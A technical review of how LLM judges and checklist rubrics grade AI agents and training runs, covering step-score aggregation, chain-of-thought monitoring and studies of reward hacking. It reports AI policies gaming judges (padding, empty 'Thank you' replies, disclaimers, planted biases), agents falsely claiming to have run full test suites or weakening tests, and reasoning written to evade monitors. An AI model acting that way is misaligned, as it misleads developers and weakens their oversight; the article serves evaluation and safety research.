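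Its only results come from a similar test on ordinary text, with one small judge, a compressed version of Qwen2.5-7B. On English answers, the judge preferred the undamaged version 81.5% of the time, but its verdict was the same in both orders for only 63% of pairs. It chose an answer padded with repeated sentences in 7.5% of the English comparisons and 25% of the Hindi ones. With ten source answers per language, these are 3 and 10 choices out of 40, too few to establish a difference between the languages. They are also weak evidence of how a stronger judge would perform when reading an agent's log.

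Mohammadi's planted faults are better evidence of what judges miss. One judge caught every skipped eligibility check but overlooked most of the invented promises. A skipped check is easy to find using the written procedure, but to detect an invented promise, the judge must compare what the agent told the customer with everything the company allows.

Artificial damage can also be easier to detect than an agent's own mistakes. Suppose an agent looks up the weather in Paris, and the tester changes the city's name in the record but leaves the result unchanged. The judge may notice that the call and its result no longer match. If the agent had looked up the wrong city itself, the call and result would match, and the judge could find the mistake only by comparing them with the task. Some damage may not make a run worse. A missing intermediate step might have been unnecessary, and a tool might ignore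 an extra argument. A developer who uses such a test should check that each change breaks something, and add mistakes from real runs.

### Combining scores for steps

When a judge scores each step separately, someone has to decide how to turn those scores into a score for the run. The choice affects what the agent learns. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, studied it with process reward models, which are models trained to score the individual steps of a solution. Reinforcement learning normally credits each step with the sum of the scores from that step to the end. If $r_i$ is the score of step $i$, the credit for step $t$ in a run of $n$ steps is

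$$G_t = r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_n$$

(Many algorithms also count later scores for less.) Any extra step with a positive score raises the total, even if the work did not need it. Cheng and colleagues propose using the minimum instead. The worst step, $w$, sets the value of the whole run, and the credit becomes

$$G_t = \begin{cases}\min(r_t,\dots,r_n) & \text{if } t \le w\\ 0 & \text{if } t > w\end{cases}$$

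The worst step and the steps that led to it share the blame, and later steps receive none. Adding a step can't raise the minimum step score.

For example, suppose a judge grading the bug-fixing agent gives 0.8 to each of three sound early steps, 0.5 to rereading a file, 0.4 to a correct but difficult fix, and −1 to a wrong fix.

| Run | Sum | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three sound steps, correct fix | 2.8 | 0.70 | 0.4 |
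| Three sound steps, wrong fix | 1.4 | 0.35 | −1.0 |
| The same wrong fix, plus six rereadings | 4.4 | 0.44 | −1.0 |
| Three sound steps, six rereadings, no fix | 5.4 | 0.60 | 0.5 |

When step scores are summed, six pointless rereadings lift the run with the wrong fix above the run with the correct one, and the run that never attempts a fix scores highest. Averaging reduces the reward for padding but doesn't remove it, since easy steps still raise a poor average. Taking the minimum gives no credit for padding, but it still ranks the run without a fix above the run with a correct one, because the agent avoided the hard step on which it would have scored lowest.

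Cheng and colleagues saw versions of both problems when they trained models on about 8,000 mathematics problems. The process reward model gave high scores to steps that discussed how to approach a problem. When they summed the step scores, the policy learned to produce such steps without solving anything. The run collapsed at training step 25, and by training step 80 one model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, averaged about 30 on five mathematics benchmarks, down from 39.5 before training.

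With the minimum, training remained stable for more than 200 steps, but at step 270 the proxy score rose while the share of correct answers fell sharply. The policy had learned to write replies such as "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or nothing at all. The reward model scored each step based only on the text up to that point, so it gave these replies a high score even though no solution followed. This form of hacking appeared in every experiment that used only the process scores.

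The most helpful change was to supply verified answers for about 800 of the problems, a tenth of the total, and reward the policy when its answer matched. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the best saved version then averaged 53.3 on the benchmarks, compared with 48 to 49 when training used only the step scores or only verified answers. Nearly all of that gain came from one competition set, AMC23, though the combination also did best for the two other base models. Training that summed the step scores still collapsed when verified answers were added.

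Even solutions with correct answers could reinforce bad habits. In a separate run that doubled the weight of the step scores, the policy began to produce long, highly repetitive solutions that still ended in the right answer. The program that checked the answers accepted these solutions, and training collapsed within five updates. When the researchers gave no reward to solutions with too much repetition, the policy learned to repeat itself in ways their measure didn't detect.

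The minimum may suit mathematics better than long agent runs. One false step usually ruins a proof, but an agent can notice and repair a mistake, and the minimum would still score the run as if it hadn't. The minimum is also sensitive to the judge's errors. If a judge wrongly fails 2% of sound steps, it has a 64% chance ($1-0.98^{50}$) of failing at least one step in a run of 50 sound steps. For agents, the minimum is probably best kept for steps that nobody can undo, such as deleting data or sending a confidential file.

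A checklist with a fixed number of criteria avoids the padding problem if the judge marks each criterion once for the whole run. An agent that explains its plan ten times then earns no more than one that explains it once. Grading the run as a whole can also reveal faults that no single step contains. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company added monitoring of whole runs after a long-running model failed in ways that earlier evaluations had not captured.

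### Should graders see the agent's reasoning?

Many models write out a chain of thought, which is reasoning that comes before an action or answer. Experiments in 2026 found that judges often favor this reasoning over the recorded evidence, and that checklists reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports a similar result from the UK government's AI Security Institute, which had GPT-6.2 Astra look for violations by GPT-6 Astra in a security simulation. GPT-6.2 Astra missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning.

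The published account doesn't give the number of runs or explain the decline. The judge and agent also came from the same model family, so the reasoning may have persuaded this judge more easily than it would another. Other research found that reasoning can reveal problems the actions hide. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* states that monitoring an agent's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring its actions and outputs alone. For example, an agent might write that it intends to cheat before making a change that looks innocent.

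Using the reasoning to set rewards is more controversial. Its supporters want to give the policy better guidance, since grades for individual steps can identify which of a hundred steps was wrong and a grade for the final result can't. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, training with step scores needed about 30% as many updates as training on final answers to reach the same accuracy on one benchmark. In 2023, OpenAI researchers argued that this kind of supervision was also safer because it directly rewards reasoning that people approve of, whereas rewarding only results relies on good results coming from good reasoning.

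The objection is that the policy may learn to write its reasoning for the grader. Suppose two attempts at the bug fix both run the failing case and ignore the output. In one, the agent writes that it is running the case only to earn the points. In the other, it writes that the output confirms its diagnosis. A grader that reads the reasoning will favour the second attempt, and training will make the honest remark rarer without improving the diagnosis. Developers then lose the clearest sign that something was wrong. This sign is valuable because, according to OpenAI's paper *CoT Monitoring*, the company's agents found more complex hacks that were harder to detect as it scaled up reinforcement learning.

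OpenAI agrees with the objection. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) sets out early guidelines for the evidence a developer should have before continuing a large training run. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, one guideline is that automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that models don't learn to evade the monitors that read it.

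Developers have found this separation hard to maintain. OpenAI discovered that graders had seen the reasoning of several recent models during part of their training. Its analysis found no clear loss of monitorability (how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour from what the model writes and does), but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agreed with that analysis. Redwood's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a similar error at Anthropic, which exposed about 8% of the reasoning passages to the reward function for Claude Mythos and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. These accidents suggest that limited exposure need not cause obvious damage, but they are weak evidence on the main question because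 deliberately grading all the reasoning would put far more pressure on it.

Hiding the reasoning from graders also doesn't guarantee that it is complete or honest. In a 2025 Anthropic experiment, researchers gave models hints about the answers to test questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used only 25% of the time on average. When the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that followed the hints, the models often invented justifications for those answers. Other researchers have since disputed how much this measure proves, because a hint can influence the written steps without being named.

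Newer models also have more control over what they write in their reasoning. When OpenAI asked models to alter their reasoning in specified ways, GPT-6 Astra complied in 60.9% of cases for passages of roughly a thousand tokens, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki, 2026) reports that reinforcement learning and training on model-written data can both increase this control. The measure is an imperfect proxy, since a model that can disguise its reasoning on request may not do so unasked. Pachocki still expects models' reasoning to become harder to monitor as they grow more capable.

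A middle position is to reward reasoning for how much it lets a reader predict about the model's output, without judging whether the reasoning is good. Bakker and Anwar (2026) tested this in *Monitorability Is Trainable* on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, one of them because of training against a monitor, and monitorability improved in all three. The method avoids a direct incentive to please a grader. But reasoning can let a reader predict an action accurately and still give a false motive for it, so the method would not necessarily expose the agent that reproduces a failure only to earn points.

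Keeping reasoning out of the reward is less of a drawback for agents that use tools than it is in mathematics, where the written steps are the work itself. A grader can judge the commands, results and changed files, while a separate monitor reads the reasoning without influencing the reward. The reward does provide less guidance this way, since the grader may not be able to tell a careful diagnosis from a lucky guess. The separation also weakens if developers keep adjusting the training until the monitor stops raising alarms, because they are then selecting for reasoning that passes the monitor.

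### Criteria tied to logged events

The checklist for the bug-fixing agent has this weakness. The judge can't tell from "Ran the full test suite" whether the agent's own claim is enough. The following version keeps the weights but bases each criterion on something the software recorded.

| Criterion | Weight | Met only if |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduced the failure first | 2 | Before the first edit, the log contains a command that runs the failing case, and the output contains the error from the bug report |
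| Changed the code at the cause | 3 | The comparison of files before and after the run includes a change to the code that produced the error, and the failing case passes when the operator runs it again |
| Ran the full test suite afterwards | 2 | After the last edit, the log contains the command for the whole suite, and it ran to the end with no tests filtered out |
| Said what was left untested | 1 | The closing message names every group of tests that the log does not show running after the last edit |
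| Edited a test to make it pass | −2 | The comparison of files includes an existing test that the agent weakened, deleted or switched off |

In the original example, the agent ran one test and claimed to have run them all. The log contains no command for the full suite, so the claim earns no credit and the agent scores 0.7, as it would with a correct judge, instead of 0.9. The fourth criterion still requires the judge to read the agent's message, but only to compare it with the log. If every test ran after the last edit, the agent has nothing to disclose and meets the criterion.

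The words "after the last edit" are needed because an agent could run the whole suite successfully, make one more change and truthfully report that the tests had passed, though they had never tested the final code. The judge also has to look at the command as well as its output, because an agent can print "412 tests passed" without running any. Requiring the judge to quote the relevant entry makes such substitutions easier to spot. A program could check most of the third criterion without a judge, and could give the judge a list of changed test files for the fifth.

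Grading an agent's steps depends on a log that the agent can't alter. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI's guidelines recommend keeping records in tamper-proof storage, for example storage where entries can't be changed once written. File comparisons should likewise use copies that the operator made before and after the run, since the agent's own summary may leave out some changes.

Logged events can prove that a step took place, but not that it served its purpose. An agent that runs the failing case and ignores the output still earns two points under the new wording. The criterion for the cause is also only partly verifiable. The repair that wrongly relied on the order of tied records would satisfy it, because the changed code is in the right place and the original failing case passes.

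## What happens when a model is trained against a checklist judge

Training a model on a checklist score can make undeserved passes more common, such as the pass given to the repair that relied on the order of tied records. But early studies of checklist rewards reported clear improvements, and undeserved passes can't explain all of them.

### Early gains from checklist rewards

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions with different rewards. In the simplest version, GPT-4o-mini rated each answer from 1 to 10 without any criteria. Giving the judge a checklist written for each question produced better models, with relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions.

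The smaller gain, on GPQA-Diamond, is more trustworthy because that benchmark has an answer key. GPT-4o-mini graded the HealthBench answers and also supplied the training rewards, so a policy that had learned to get undeserved credit from it during training would get it again on HealthBench.

Part of the HealthBench gain came from reference answers. In a smaller comparison on HealthBench questions, the policy scored 23.9% after training on plain ratings and 35.9% after training on checklists that a model wrote using a reference answer. It scored 32.0% with checklists written without the reference answer, only slightly more than the 31.7% it reached when the judge compared each answer with the reference. The best results also came from judges that gave one overall rating, as in the test with altered medical answers, rather than from adding up weighted verdicts.

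*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) used checklist scores to rank responses, then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the rankings. The checklists covered 130,000 instructions, and some criteria came with a program to check them. The model improved by a relative 5.4% to 6.9% on three benchmarks, while other kinds of AI feedback gave mixed results. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes a study that combined checklist rewards for open-ended questions with automatic checks for questions that have a fixed answer. The combination worked better than either reward alone. Cheng and colleagues found much the same when they added verified answers to step scores in mathematics.

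These comparisons mainly cover the finished model, so they don't show whether the judge's score diverged from the quality of the work during training, or whether some qualities got worse while the total improved.

### Research plans graded by a copy of their author

Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, examined both questions using a judge as closely related to the policy as possible. They trained Qwen3-30B to write research plans and used a frozen copy of the model from before training as the judge. The judge's advantage was a ten-item checklist, hidden from the policy, that another model had drawn from a published paper on the same problem.

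The judge marked a criterion as met only if the relevant part of the plan broke none of seven general guidelines, such as being specific and using money and effort efficiently. The researchers also penalised any plan over 750 words, because early runs had produced much longer plans. A long plan is likely to touch on more criteria, and AI judges tend to favour length anyway.

Twenty-five machine-learning experts then compared plans from the trained and original models for 100 research goals, with three experts per goal. They preferred the trained model's plan in 70% of comparisons and rated its plans 7.9 out of 10 on average, against 7.3 for the original model's. The trained model did best on meeting the stated requirements, where it won 77% of comparisons, and on the research results the experts expected from each plan, where it won 73%. But it won only 44% on clarity and 36% on feasibility,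 which covered unnecessary steps and complexity.

Feasibility fell even though efficiency was one of the seven guidelines, because the judge applied that guideline badly. Its efficiency scores kept rising during training, while those from Claude Sonnet 4, an outside grader with the same checklists, fell. The two graders' overall scores began to diverge at about step 120. Later plans contained more superfluous detail, which Goel and colleagues suspect was fooling the judge, so they used the version of the model from step 100. The experts' 70% therefore comes from a run that the researchers cut short with the help of an outside grader.

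A copy of the policy may well share its bias toward elaborate plans, but the study can't establish this because it didn't include a judge of similar strength from another model family. The copy may instead have been too weak a judge. In a test with a smaller policy, replacing a 4-billion-parameter judge with the 30-billion-parameter one raised the share of criteria met from 21.7% to 23.3%, as graded by Claude Sonnet 4. Both judges were Qwen models, and the run with the larger judge was also twice as long.

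The experts judged the plans without carrying them out. For medicine and the other sciences, only AI judges measured the improvement, a relative gain of 12% to 22%. On the machine-learning plans, those judges agreed only weakly with the experts (Cohen's kappa of 0.30), so the gains in the other fields are less certain.

### Weak and strong training judges

Mahmoud and colleagues tested how much the choice of judge matters. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct four times, twice on medical questions and twice on science questions. In each field, GPT-4o-mini judged one run and the more expensive GPT-OSS-120B judged the other, with identical training settings. Before training, GPT-4o-mini had given false credit about two to four times as often as GPT-OSS-120B.

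The reference score came from GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which applied the same checklists to the same answers. A difference between the proxy and reference scores must therefore come from the judges and not from the criteria. Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit and calculated how many of them the reference models rejected. They call this the exploitation rate:

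$$E = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,N_i\,J_i}{\sum_i w_i\,N_i}$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of criterion $i$. $N_i$ is 1 if the training judge marks the criterion as met now but didn't at the previous check, and $J_i$ is 1 if all three reference models mark it as not met. The sum runs over every criterion for 300 test questions.

To illustrate the calculation, suppose the training judge credited the bug-fixing agent with only the first of its four positive criteria at the earlier check and with all four at the later one.

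| Criterion | Weight | Newly credited? | Reference models that reject it | Counts as exploitation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduced the failure first | 2 | No | 0 of 3 | No |
| Changed the code at the cause | 3 | Yes | 0 of 3 | No |
| Ran the full test suite afterwards | 2 | Yes | 3 of 3 | Yes |
| Said what was left untested | 1 | Yes | 2 of 3 | No |

The new credits have a total weight of 6, and the unanimously rejected one has a weight of 2, so the exploitation rate is 33%. If two rejections were enough, the rate would be 50%. The rate covers only new credits, so an old false credit that the judge repeats doesn't affect it.

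| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Stayed between 15% and 21% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, most of the newly earned credit was false by the end of training. A larger policy didn't prevent this. When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run with 14-billion and 32-billion-parameter models, the rate of false credit again started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points, although the larger models gave better answers.

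The rate could have risen without the policy producing false credits any faster. If every interval brought 30 false credits of equal weight, the rate would still climb from 39% to 65% if the genuine new credits fell from 47 to 16. The scores are better evidence of hacking. GPT-4o-mini's score kept rising to the end of the medical run, while the reference score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then slipped to 0.36. The policy kept most of its real improvement, but training past step 250 added no more.

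The pattern was similar on HealthBench, where doctors wrote the checklists and GPT-4.1 did the grading. The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge reached 0.319 at step 350 and was still at 0.316 at step 450.

Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration only once, so they can't say how much the results would vary with a different random seed. Their confidence intervals reflect only the choice of test questions. Chance seems unlikely to explain the large difference between the judges, because that difference appeared in both fields and the rise under GPT-4o-mini recurred in both larger policies. Smaller details, such as the exact step at which quality peaked, are less certain.

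The exploitation that remained under GPT-OSS-120B is harder to interpret. Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the judges with human experts on answers from older GPT-4 models, using macro-F1, an accuracy measure that weights met and unmet criteria equally. GPT-OSS-120B, each reference model, and the reference models' unanimous verdict all scored about 80 out of 100. When GPT-OSS-120B credits a criterion that the reference models reject, this test therefore gives no strong reason to side with the reference models, and some of the 15% to 28% may be their mistakes. But the policy had trained against GPT-OSS-120B and not against the reference models, so its answers were more likely to exploit GPT-OSS-120B's weaknesses.

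### Three kinds of false credit

Across the four runs, Mahmoud and colleagues found 53,447 cases in which the training judge credited a criterion that all three reference models rejected. GPT-5.4 described the judge's error in each case, and a smaller OpenAI model sorted the descriptions into three groups, each with two subtypes. The examples in the table are invented.

| Kind of false credit | Subtype | Share of cases | Example |
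|---|---|---|---|
| Partial satisfaction (36.0%) | One of two required elements is missing | 32.9% | The criterion asks for a dose and how often to take it, but the answer gives only the dose |
| | A list is too short | 3.1% | The criterion asks for three symptoms, and the answer names two |
| Treating something unstated as stated (34.6%) | The judge infers the claim | 17.9% | The answer must say that a drug is unsafe in pregnancy, but it only tells pregnant patients to see a doctor |
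| | The supporting explanation is missing | 16.6% | The answer recommends a scan but doesn't give the required reason |
| Imprecise checking (29.4%) | The answer covers the right topic but not the required claim | 21.1% | The answer must say that plasma increases more than red cells in pregnancy, but it only says that the blood changes |
| | A related concept replaces the right one | 8.3% | The criterion asks about type 1 diabetes, and the answer discusses type 2 |

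The judges' most common failure was to mark a criterion with several parts as met when not every part was, even though their prompt told them to require every part. Splitting such criteria may therefore help more than a better reminder.

GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many false credits as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions of each kind were nearly the same for both judges and hardly changed during training. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that these failures reflect basic limits of checking answers against a checklist rather than the blind spots of one model. Their evidence is thin. OpenAI developed both training judges and both models that described and sorted the failures, so the judges may make similar errors, and the sorting may have hidden differences between them. Both judges also used the same checklists, and a checklist full of two-part criteria gives any judge many chances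 to miss a part. Running the experiment with a training judge from another developer would be a better test.

The boundaries between the groups are also unclear. A recommendation without its required reason could count as a missing explanation or as one of two missing elements, so the exact shares depend on how the sorting model classified such cases.

### A stopping signal from the policy itself

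Running three frontier models at every check is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore looked for a way to tell from the policy alone when it had stopped improving. They gave the policy the checklist along with the question and collected ten answers. They then measured how probable the policy found those answers with the checklist in view and without it. The difference is the self-internalization gap:

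$$\Delta = \text{average of }\bigl(\ell_{\text{without}} - \ell_{\text{with}}\bigr)$$

Each $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token. The gap is normally negative because the answers are more predictable when the checklist is visible. For example, if $\ell$ is −0.7 with the checklist and −1.2 without it, the gap is −0.5. As the policy learns to write such answers without seeing the checklist, the gap moves towards zero.

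This works only if the policy can write good answers when it sees the checklist. The original model could already do so, with a reference score on medical questions of 0.75 with the checklist in view and 0.25 without it. The policy's checklist-guided answers stayed good throughout the runs with GPT-4o-mini, so the gap didn't shrink merely because the target got worse.

Within each run, the gap and the reference score had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97. Under GPT-4o-mini, the gap came closest to zero in the middle of training, then levelled off or widened. In all four runs, the gap was closest to zero within 100 steps of the best reference score. GPT-4o-mini's own score was highest at or near the end, so tracking it would not have shown when to stop training.

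Stopping on time would have made only a small difference here. In the medical runs with GPT-4o-mini at three model sizes, choosing the version with the best gap lost at most 0.13% in reference score, while choosing the one with the best training score lost between 0.45% and 1.81%. The gap also can't reveal a quality that the checklist omits, because its target is an answer written to satisfy the checklist. Under GPT-OSS-120B, the gap kept shrinking until the end of training, which suggested that the policy was still improving, but judges who didn't see the checklist disagreed.

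### Higher checklist scores and worse answers

To look for omissions, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the original model with the final version from the medical run under GPT-OSS-120B. The same three reference models judged pairs of answers to 500 questions, once with the checklist and once without it. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they used the checklist, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't. Excluding every question on which either comparison was a tie, the figures are 86.3% and 82.2%.

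The judges without a checklist also rated several qualities from 1 to 7.

| Quality | Original model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Mahmoud and colleagues trace this to what the checklists reward. They had a language model classify 12,956 criteria. Criteria that reward including something, such as a fact, warning or heading, carried 90.2% of the weight, and criteria that penalise faults, such as false statements or invented details, carried 8.6%. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of fault criteria met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest rise, from 25.6% to 60.4%, was for safety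 disclaimers, which are easy to add to almost any medical answer.

The answers also became nearly three times as long. The researchers compared each question's answers at different stages of training to separate the effect of training from the difficulty of the questions. Answers that met more inclusion criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more false claims (0.20), but not a higher proportion of false claims. The policy seems to have made more mistakes mainly because it made more claims.

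This affects how to read the fall in factual correctness. The judges had instructions to base that rating on the number of false claims, with the lowest rating for answers containing five or more, and to prefer a short, fully accurate answer to a long list with several errors. A long answer could therefore lose points even if its claims were as reliable as those in a short one. That preference may still be right, since any false claim could harm a patient, but the judges without a checklist were not neutral about length. No human readers compared the answers, so we don't know whether doctors or patients would have chosen the original model as often.

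The analysis also doesn't prove that the imbalance in the checklists caused the decline. To test this, researchers would have to train policies on checklists that differed only in how much weight they gave to faults. Mahmoud and colleagues suggested such experiments but didn't run them.

Their repeat of the analysis on HealthBench doesn't fill this gap either. HealthBench gives 22.5% of its weight to faults, and the judges chose the original model less often there, on about 57% of the questions without a tie. Mahmoud and colleagues see the smaller effect as consistent with the better balance. But they tested the same trained policy on both sets of questions, and the judges weren't given the HealthBench checklists, so the balance of those checklists can't have affected the judges' choices. A more likely reason is that the answers to HealthBench questions grew only about 70% longer during training.

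A stronger training judge reduced the harm. When GPT-5.4 graded overall quality without a checklist, the medicine model lost 2.26 points after training against GPT-4o-mini and 0.95 after training against GPT-OSS-120B. In science, the losses were 1.65 and 0.31. Even the best of the four runs, science with GPT-OSS-120B, produced a model that won only 37.6% of its comparisons with the original.

Goel and colleagues' experts, on the other hand, clearly preferred the trained model. One reason may be the word limit, which prevented their policy from earning credit by writing more. The two studies also differ in task, model and type of grader, so the comparison is only suggestive. But the experts' complaints about unnecessary complexity look like a milder form of the same problem.

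All these policies wrote single answers and did not carry out tasks with tools. An agent might expand its closing report in the same way, since adding a sentence takes very little effort. It would have less room to do so if a criterion required a logged command.

### When a policy discovers a planted bias

Mahmoud and colleagues studied the natural weaknesses of real judges, so they couldn't say exactly when the policy began to exploit any one of them. Wang and colleagues could identify that point because they planted the weakness themselves. In their test environment, CHERRL, a judge added 0.5 to the score of any response with a chosen feature. The features were particular words or phrases, a polite closing, self-praise and a rigid three-part layout. The tasks came from HealthBench and from VerInstruct, a set of instructions with conditions to follow.

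They dated the onset of hacking to the first step at which two measures both passed a threshold: the average bonus and the share of the highest-scoring responses that contained the planted feature. Since the choice of thresholds is somewhat arbitrary, they tried twelve combinations, took the most common result as the onset and reported the full range.

| Planted feature | Tasks | Onset (training step) | Range | Early odds ratio |
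|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite closing | HealthBench | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| Favoured phrase | HealthBench | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| Favoured word | VerInstruct | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| Three-part layout | VerInstruct | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| Self-praise | HealthBench | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| Self-praise | VerInstruct | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |
| Polite closing | VerInstruct | Never exploited | | |
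| Three-part layout | HealthBench | Never exploited | | |

The judge's bias toward polite closings was the first one the policy exploited on medical questions, but the policy never exploited it on VerInstruct, probably because such closings are rare there. Predicting hacking therefore requires knowing the task as well as the judge's biases.

The odds ratio in the last column is the odds of finding the feature in a successful response divided by the odds of finding it in an unsuccessful one, measured over the first 60 steps. A ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in successful responses. Wang and colleagues argue that such features spread early because training reinforces them along with the good work. Self-praise was more common in unsuccessful responses, and the policy took much longer to exploit it.

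The pattern is plausible, but it rests on only six runs, and mostly on the two with self-praise. The other ratios are close together and not very stable. When the researchers repeated the three-part layout run with a bonus of 1.0, the ratio was 0.95 and onset came at step 262. That ratio is higher than the one for the favoured phrase on HealthBench, which the policy exploited by step 91. Onset also varied with the size of the bonus. For the favoured phrase, it came at step 133 with a bonus of 0.3 and at step 70 with a bonus of 1.0.

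Once hacking had begun, most features spread quickly, but the three-part layout took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30% frequency, whatever the size of the bonus. The layout may have been hard for the policy to produce. When the researchers asked for it directly, the original model got it right only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

Hacking also affected performance on separate tests. The policy scored 42.8 on HealthBench before training and 47.4 after training without a planted bias. Training with the self-praise bonus lowered its score to 36.1. With the favoured phrase it scored 44.4, a slight improvement even though it had exploited the bias. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers, some policies that had learned to hack showed little decline. Wang and colleagues suggest that the comparing model may reward the same features.

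The policy was Qwen3-4B, and Qwen3.5-27B both supplied the unbiased score and detected the planted feature. Using models from one family has little effect on the onset dates, because the unbiased score cancels out of the average bonus, which is 0.5 times the share of responses with the feature. It is a bigger problem for claims about quality, because a Qwen judge may miss faults that a Qwen policy makes. Two of the researchers checked the unbiased score by hand on samples from 24 training steps and differed from it by 0.095 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. This check was small, and the average size of the difference doesn't show whether the judge was consistently too generous.

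### Finding the onset in training logs

A developer using an ordinary judge has no unbiased score to compare the judge's scores with. Wang and colleagues therefore built an agent that looks for hacking in the training logs. It reads the prompts, responses, checklists and proxy scores from each step, but not the bonus or the unbiased score. It compares early responses with late ones, hypothesizes what changed, and then searches the steps in between for where the change began.

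The agent detected hacking in all six runs where it had occurred. With Qwen3.5-plus as the underlying model, its estimates were 20 steps from the reference onset on average. The largest error was 82 steps, for the three-part layout, but that estimate still fell within the broad range of possible onsets. Each search cost about five cents in computing. General coding agents also detected all six cases but dated them less accurately. A simpler monitor, which judged 16 fixed points in training separately, missed three of the six. Giving it the proxy scores didn't help.

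Wang and colleagues report how the agent did on the six runs with hacking but not on the two where the policy never exploited the bias, so the agent's false-alarm rate is unknown. A developer needs that figure before halting an expensive run on the agent's advice. The planted features were also easy to see in the text, and each run had only one. A policy that gradually learns to satisfy half of a two-part criterion would be much harder to spot.

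Even when the agent estimated the onset of a problem accurately, it sometimes misidentified the problem. One version came within one step of the onset of the self-praise bias on HealthBench but described the problem as a formatting template. A developer who acted on that diagnosis would have corrected how the judge treated formatting and left the reward for self-praise in place.

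## Which criteria to write

A developer who has identified what a policy exploits still has to change the checklist, and a badly chosen criterion can lead the judge to give undeserved credit or to reject good work for lacking something the task never required. Several experiments have varied the checklist's content while keeping the judge and the work the same.

### The same judge with different criteria

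*Rubrics Carry the Standard* (Asgari, Ying and colleagues, 2026) examines the grading of security reports, in which an agent inspects a company's cloud system and lists its weaknesses. The researchers invented twelve such systems, each with an inventory of settings and two weaknesses that a correct report had to mention. For each system they prepared two correct reports and four with a single flaw: a missed weakness, an invented one, one attributed to the wrong resource, or an exaggerated account of what an attacker could do. They therefore knew the right verdict for all 72 reports. The judge saw the inventory, the report and a checklist, and a report passed only if it met every criterion.

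The researchers wrote six criteria for each system by hand, and Claude Opus 5.5 wrote another twelve from the inventory. Claude Sonnet 5.5 then judged the reports with the criteria presented in three ways.

| Format | Correct reports passed, six hand-written criteria | Correct reports passed, twelve generated criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Separate yes-or-no questions | 95.8% | 4.2% |
| One paragraph, one overall verdict | 97.9% | 4.2% |
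| Each criterion scored 1 to 5, with 4 needed to pass | 95.8% | 8.3% |

Every flawed report failed under both checklists in all three formats. Changing the judge made little difference. With yes-or-no questions, Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 passed 95.8% to 100% of correct reports using the hand-written checklist, and 0% to 4.2% using the generated one.

The generated criteria required things that a correct report didn't need. In one system, anyone on the internet could read a folder of payroll files, and the logs that would show who had read them were switched off. A correct report had to state both facts. The generated checklist also required a recommendation to close the folder and a remark about missing resource locks, a minor protection against accidental changes. Only 20.8% of correct reports passed even the first four criteria, which Opus had ranked as the most important.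 With hand-written criteria, 95.8% of correct reports passed whether the checklist had two, four or six criteria. Two criteria caught 52% of the flawed reports, four caught 74% and six caught all of them.

The criteria were still necessary. When the judges had no checklist and only decided whether a report was correct, they passed every correct report, but Sonnet also passed every report with a missed weakness, and Opus passed 75% of those reports.

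### When every criterion must pass

If a piece of work has to meet all $n$ criteria, and the judge passes correct work on criterion $i$ with probability $p_i$, independently of the others, the chance that correct work passes the whole checklist is

$$P = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n$$

If a report must pass all twelve criteria on a checklist, and each criterion passes 95% of correct reports, only $0.95^{12} \approx 54\%$ of correct reports will pass, assuming the criteria reject reports independently. For 95% of correct reports to pass overall, each criterion would have to pass 99.6% of them. A reviewer might miss the problem because each criterion alone rejects only one correct report in twenty. The overall pass rate would be 95% if all twelve criteria rejected the same reports, and 40% if no two rejected the same one.

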